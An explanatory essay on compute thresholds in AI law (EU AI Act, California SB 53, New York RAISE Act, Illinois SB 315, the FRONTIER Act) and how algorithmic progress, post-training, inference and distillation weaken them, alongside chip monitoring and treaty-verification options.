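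The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, keep the model secure and report serious incidents.

California was the first of three US states to pass similar laws. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained or begun training a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Frontier developers must publish basic information about a new model by the time they release it and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

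A frontier developer whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, defined as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. It must send the state a summary of any such risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, originally classed developers as large if they had spent more than $100 million on training compute. An amendment signed in March 2026 replaced this test with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and requires large developers to file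 a disclosure statement with the state every two years.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require yearly audits by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026)). Some of its duties begin in 2027, but large developers have until January 2028 to comply with the rules on safety plans and audits (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)).

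| Rule | Training compute | Extra company test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological models | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | None | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | $500 million revenue for the main duties | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | $500 million revenue for the main duties | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
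| Illinois's SB 315 | 10²⁶ | $500 million revenue for the main duties | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |

The revenue test can only narrow the reach of these state laws. A company with $10 billion in revenue has no duties if its models stay below 10²⁶ operations, and a small company above that level has only basic duties. In California and New York, the civil penalties for breaking the main rules also apply only to large developers. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in that group.

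Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by early December 2026. A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would use the same threshold of 10²⁶. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the bill as introduced in July would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas, but the version summarized in November would let stricter state laws stand.

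### How a fixed number goes out of date

Suppose a dangerous capability first takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the EU threshold. The table shows how much compute the same capability would take in later years if algorithmic efficiency improves 3-fold a year (a low estimate) or 10-fold a year (Anson Ho's best guess).

| Years later | FLOP needed at 3-fold a year | FLOP needed at 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
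| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 10²³ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 10²² |

The cost would fall from about $17 million to $630,000 at the slower rate, or to $17,000 at the faster one, if each operation cost what DeepSeek paid in V3's final training run. Cheaper chips would reduce the cost further.

A threshold can stop covering a capability within months if the first model to have it was only slightly above the threshold. Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, twice the American threshold. A follower could match it with less than 10²⁶ FLOP after about eight months at the slower rate of algorithmic progress, or under four at the faster rate. Open-weight models have recently been a similar time behind the leading models, so the first developer might have to report on the capability while the company that releases it for download does not.

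DeepSeek's V4-Pro illustrates the gap between the American and European thresholds. Its estimated training compute is about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws and just below the EU threshold of 10²⁵. The estimate leaves out post-training, which could take the total above the EU threshold.

As training budgets grow, a fixed threshold also covers more models. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The largest training runs usually grow 4-fold a year, and a developer who keeps up with that rate moves from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP in 20 months. Many of the models covered in 2030 may be unremarkable by then, but regulators would have to read reports about all of them.

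These two problems require opposite corrections. A threshold of 10²⁶ would have to rise 4-fold a year to keep covering only the largest models, reaching 6.4 × 10²⁷ after three years. To keep covering a fixed capability, it would have to fall to a third of its value each year, reaching 3.7 × 10²⁴ over the same period. These figures differ by a factor of about 1,700, so legislators have to choose between covering the largest models and covering a particular dangerous capability.

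### Is compute good enough as a first filter?

In 2024 the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that compute thresholds were shortsighted. According to Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), Hooker's view is that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable and that more compute does not always bring more risk. Hooker also objected that thresholds ignore how people use a model after training, including methods that improve its answers by applying more computation to each one.

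Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure of risk, but think Hooker misunderstands what thresholds are for. In their view, a threshold should identify models that deserve a closer look, and the precautions a developer has to take should then depend on evaluations of the model. Governments may sometimes impose precautions from the start, but should be able to remove them if the evaluation shows little danger.

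They give several reasons for using compute as the first filter:

- Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and people are likely to use and rely on them more.
- A developer can estimate the total before training begins, whereas nobody can test a model that does not exist yet.
- Calculating the total is cheap, and a cloud company can help to check it without learning how the model works.
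- Large training runs are expensive, so the rules mostly affect companies that can afford to comply.
- With a given method, a developer who cuts compute to avoid the rules usually gets a weaker model.

Risk estimates and capability tests would indicate danger more accurately than compute, but they are harder to carry out and come too late to serve as a first filter. Heim and Koessler also considered effective compute, which includes algorithmic efficiency, and found it much harder to measure.

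Their argument is stronger for harmless models that cross the threshold than for dangerous models that stay below it. Evaluation can clear a harmless model, at some cost, but a dangerous model below the threshold never has to undergo the evaluation that would have exposed the danger. Heim and Koessler reply that other laws partly cover low-compute models with dangerous specialised uses, and that efficiency improves gradually enough for regulators to adapt. Hooker's criticism is therefore strong against using compute alone to judge how dangerous a model is, but weaker against using it to choose which models to examine first.

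### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and about 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. Developers also fine-tuned models too often for regulators to keep recalculating the total. This advice is less sound now that companies have expanded reinforcement learning, as OpenAI reportedly did for GPT-5. The California and New York laws count compute used after pretraining as well, and a recital that guides interpretation of the EU act recommends doing so.

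Counting both pretraining and post-training compute helps only if the total reflects how much post-training improves the model. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training improvements can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and spends another 10% on post-training that is worth a 10-fold increase. The model would perform like one pretrained with 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but its total of 8.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be below the state thresholds.

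Inference is a larger omission. Ansari found that none of the EU act, the 2023 order and the UK's voluntary approach attaches duties to inference compute. In an illustrative case from *Beyond Training*, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could reach a capability that would otherwise need 10²⁶ FLOP of training by sampling many answers or reasoning for longer.

AISI's cyber tests provide a rough check on that hundredfold saving. In them, a 20-fold larger token budget improved performance about as much as 13 months of model progress. If effective training compute grows 12-fold a year (4-fold from larger training budgets and 3-fold from better algorithms), 13 months of progress equals about a 15-fold increase. This estimate assumes that effective compute explains all progress, and weaker models sometimes stall however many tokens they use. The comparison makes a 15-fold saving plausible for some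 cyber tasks, but a hundredfold saving would need better evidence.

Cheap inference matters less if a regulator only wants to find the most capable models. Everyone can buy more tokens, and newer models tend to gain more from them, so their ranking may change little. Cheap inference matters more if the regulator wants to cover every model above a fixed level of danger, because larger inference budgets let models under the compute threshold exceed that level.

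*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that distillation also weakens the link between a model's capability and its own training run, and recommends including inference in any measure of performance. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 800,000 answers from a stronger one, averaging 5,000 tokens each, takes about 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a fifty-thousandth of the American threshold. Counting the fine-tuned model's earlier training would give a larger total, but would still leave out the compute used to train the stronger model.

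Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) shows that New York's original RAISE Act also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if its compute cost more than $5 million. The 2026 amendment dropped that clause, and SB 53 has no equivalent. Even the original clause would have missed the fine-tuning in the example, which would cost only about $3,000 at V3's rate. In August 2026 four senators introduced the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, which is meant to stop foreign adversaries from extracting American models' capabilities, but it has not become law.

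This evidence supports using thresholds to pick out the leading developers, but it weakens any claim that a model below the threshold is safe. Ansari similarly concludes that thresholds are necessary but not sufficient. The case that they are necessary is weaker, since a regulator could in principle name companies individually or require tests from anyone who sells a model with certain abilities.

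### Would limits on compute slow research?

A strict cap on computing could protect people for longer if it also slowed the discovery of better algorithms. Barnett (2025) tested this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* by examining how much computing researchers had used to develop such algorithms. He catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he used the original paper to estimate the total compute of its experiments and the speed of the hardware.

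Some of the most important innovations took very little compute. The experiments behind the transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the researchers trained each model on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, and researchers could check them without training a full model. Some of these still needed many chips. ZeRO, which divides a model's training across machines, required hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

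Barnett then counted how many innovations a compute cap would have ruled out. Limiting researchers to the compute used to train GPT-2 would have blocked only about half, and so would limiting them to eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that caps alone would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US chip controls would be unlikely to do so in rival states, which already have enough hardware for this kind of research.

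This finding is compatible with Gundlach and colleagues' evidence that the largest gains depend on scale, because Barnett measured the compute needed to discover a method, while Gundlach and colleagues measured how much a developer gains by using it. A researcher with eight chips could have invented the transformer, but a training cap of 10¹⁶ FLOP would have prevented most of its benefit. A strict cap on training compute could therefore hold back capability even if research continued almost as before.

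A threshold would also erode more slowly if efficiency gains are smaller in smaller training runs. The three-year calculation assumes equal gains at every size, so followers would then need more than 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP. This would offer less protection if post-training and distillation, which Gundlach and colleagues' experiments did not cover, work well in small models.

Counting innovations also gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the transformer, so blocking half of the methods could remove much more or much less than half of the progress. Barnett's estimates leave out failed experiments and later tests of whether a method still helps at large scale, so discovery took more compute than they indicate. They also exclude post-training and the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI. But researchers under a cap would probably use compute more sparingly, stop unpromising experiments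 sooner and look for methods that suit small computers.

Research is also using more compute. Among innovations that required a significant amount, the total compute used grew 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, Barnett expects the median to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, with hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. A cap near those levels might then slow research, but the legal thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP would still be higher, and they do not limit how much compute can be used.

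### Finding developers, delaying spread and preventing attacks

Regulators can use a compute threshold to identify the first developers of a capability if new capabilities first appear in very large training runs. This pattern is likely when capabilities grow mainly through added compute. It is also likely when better algorithms work best at large scale, because the first developer then needs both the algorithms and the compute. The threshold would miss a developer who found a way to give a small model a new dangerous ability. The case for a lower, specialised threshold is clearest for biological models, since most take far less compute than frontier language models.

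The practical value of the compute threshold is that it gives leading developers legal duties and automatically includes newcomers. Governments can easily identify the current leaders without it, since only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, describes the purpose of California's SB 53 as producing evidence about risks to inform later policy. How much this evidence helps depends on when it arrives. The law lets companies publish their public reports on the day they release a model, which gives defenders no extra time. The summaries about internal use could provide earlier warning, but companies submit them to the state in confidence. The 2023 order also covered planned training, so it could have given the government notice before a model existed.

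A reporting duty does little to delay the spread of a capability, because followers can keep training and the leader can still publish its model's parameters. A ban could delay it. Suppose a capability takes 10²⁷ FLOP today and every country enforces a ban on training above 10²⁵. Training would have to become 100 times more efficient before anyone could legally train a model with that capability, which would take 4.2 years at the slower rate and two at the faster. Distillation from an existing model could shorten the delay, and publishing that model's parameters would end it.

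Compute thresholds do the least to prevent attacks that use a downloaded model, because none of the thresholds in the table covers running one on a rented cluster. The laws can still reduce the supply of dangerous models indirectly. California, for example, requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased parameters from theft and how they decide whether a model is safe to release. Criminals and hostile states are unlikely to follow such rules, so the protection has to come from the companies whose models they would otherwise use.

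None of this determines whether attack is easier than defence once both sides have the same model. Earlier warning helps defenders more in software than in biology, because a treatment usually takes much longer to deliver than a patch.

### Thresholds that move

Regulators could update the threshold regularly. The European Commission can change its threshold under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that no formula adjusts it automatically. It cites a recommendation to raise the figure to 10²⁶ and review it periodically. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have let a new state body set the threshold from 2027, according to the California State Assembly's *SB 1047*.

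SB 53 is more cautious. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the legislature decides whether to adopt them. The department must aim for definitions that cover models at the frontier, that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can check. Keeping the definitions at the frontier will tend to push the threshold up. The legislature acknowledged the resulting gap, stating in the law's findings that smaller companies or models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future and that new legislation may then be necessary.

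The FRONTIER Act would let an official raise its compute, revenue and spending thresholds by rule, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Raising them would account for growing budgets but worsen the erosion caused by algorithmic progress. The main drawback of a moving threshold is uncertainty, because companies plan large training runs well in advance and officials have to forecast both efficiency and budgets. The US government faced a similar task in 2002, when it raised its limit on computer exports based on an industry forecast that proved wrong.

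### Capability tests and company size

A capability test measures danger directly, for example by checking whether a model can break into a simulated network, so better algorithms do not make it obsolete the way they do a compute threshold. SB 53 already uses this approach for large developers, but lets each company choose its own capability thresholds and tests. Illinois's auditors will check whether developers comply with the law.

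The main drawback of capability tests is that they take a lot of work to do well. Evaluators need expert staff, access to the model and enough inference compute, since a model may fail with 2.5 million tokens and succeed with 50 million. A legal limit based on capability would have to specify how much inference compute and which tools the model could use, and developers could dispute both. Capability tests also cannot give notice before training. They work best when a compute threshold selects the models to test and evaluators also sample some models below the threshold to find those it missed.

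Tests of company size are simple and spare small firms the cost of complying. But they measure who can afford to comply, and a company's revenue is a poor guide to what its models can do. A well-funded laboratory with no products could train a frontier model and avoid the main duties in all three states. *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act*, a forum post about the House bill, praises it for closing this gap. The bill's basic duties would apply to anyone above the compute threshold, and further duties would depend on spending on AI development as well as revenue. The highest tier, which would require continuous outside assessment, would cover roughly five companies.

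Thresholds based on spending still miss cheap models with dangerous capabilities. Lowering them enough to include such models would also cover universities and start-ups, giving the regulator many more organizations to supervise.

### Limits on chips

Governments could instead monitor or restrict the hardware, which they can count before anyone trains a model. The 2023 order required reports on large computing clusters, and cloud companies' billing records already show who has rented how many chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that programs can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use. Researchers have not systematically tested these programs against customers who disguise their work, and a customer can also divide a job among several cloud companies.

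A meter inside each chip would be harder to avoid. H100s already contain counters that track operations, but their makers designed them to find faults, and firmware can access them. Secure meters would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Algorithms would keep improving during that time, so developers could do more with each unmonitored chip.

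The main drawback of chip limits is that they affect everyone who needs fast computers, including scientists and companies that only run finished models. Unlike training thresholds, chip limits could cover inference, but doing so makes privacy harder to protect. A cloud company can record a large training run without much detail, while checking how a customer uses a model may require looking at individual requests. Ansari rated 20 ways of governing inference and found that 15 relied on technology already in commercial use, but none was adequate against a capable state running its own system. People using open-weight models on their own computers would also escape controls that depend on cloud companies.

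### Treaties and limits on algorithmic research

An international treaty could ban large training runs instead of asking developers to report them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give figures for compute:

| Proposal | Banned above (FLOP) | Licensed or monitored above (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Scher | 10²⁴ | 10²² |
| Al Ramiah | 10²⁵ | No figure |
| Miotti | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ |
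| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ |

The compute caps in the proposed bans differ by a factor of 1,000. By compute alone, the strictest would have prohibited both DeepSeek's V3 and Evo 2. A low cap protects people for longer as algorithms improve, but compliance is much harder to verify. A thousand hidden H100s running at 40% of their theoretical speed could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, but would need about 79 years for one of 10²⁷ FLOP.

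Scher's proposal also regulates clusters above the equivalent of 16 H100s. At the same utilisation, 16 chips would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a group within the chip limit could hardly break the ban by itself. It could still use more than 10²² FLOP in under three weeks, and algorithmic progress would steadily increase the capabilities it could get from that much compute.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests requiring data centres to account for their chips' working hours. Inspectors would repeat part of the declared work in a facility that both countries trusted, then check whether the unexplained hours were enough for a banned training run. They could also restrict the data links between small groups of chips, leaving enough capacity to run a model but too little to train a large one across the groups. Most of these methods need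 years of development, and all require countries to give foreign inspectors unusual access.

Because caps on compute would have allowed about half of the innovations in Barnett's study, some treaty proposals would restrict algorithmic research as well. Such restrictions target the main reason caps weaken over time, and would be especially valuable under a low cap, where a modest improvement in efficiency could make a banned capability possible again. Barnett recommends combining caps with other measures, such as legal frameworks, and accepts that slowing research would delay benefits as well as risks.

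Such a rule would be extremely difficult to enforce. Inspectors can count chips, but they would struggle to detect a researcher who works out a better training method on paper and tests it on a few machines. Interviews and whistleblower protection might reveal an organised programme, though probably not a small team. The rule would also restrict much harmless work, since methods that make a dangerous model cheaper to train often do the same for medical and scientific models.
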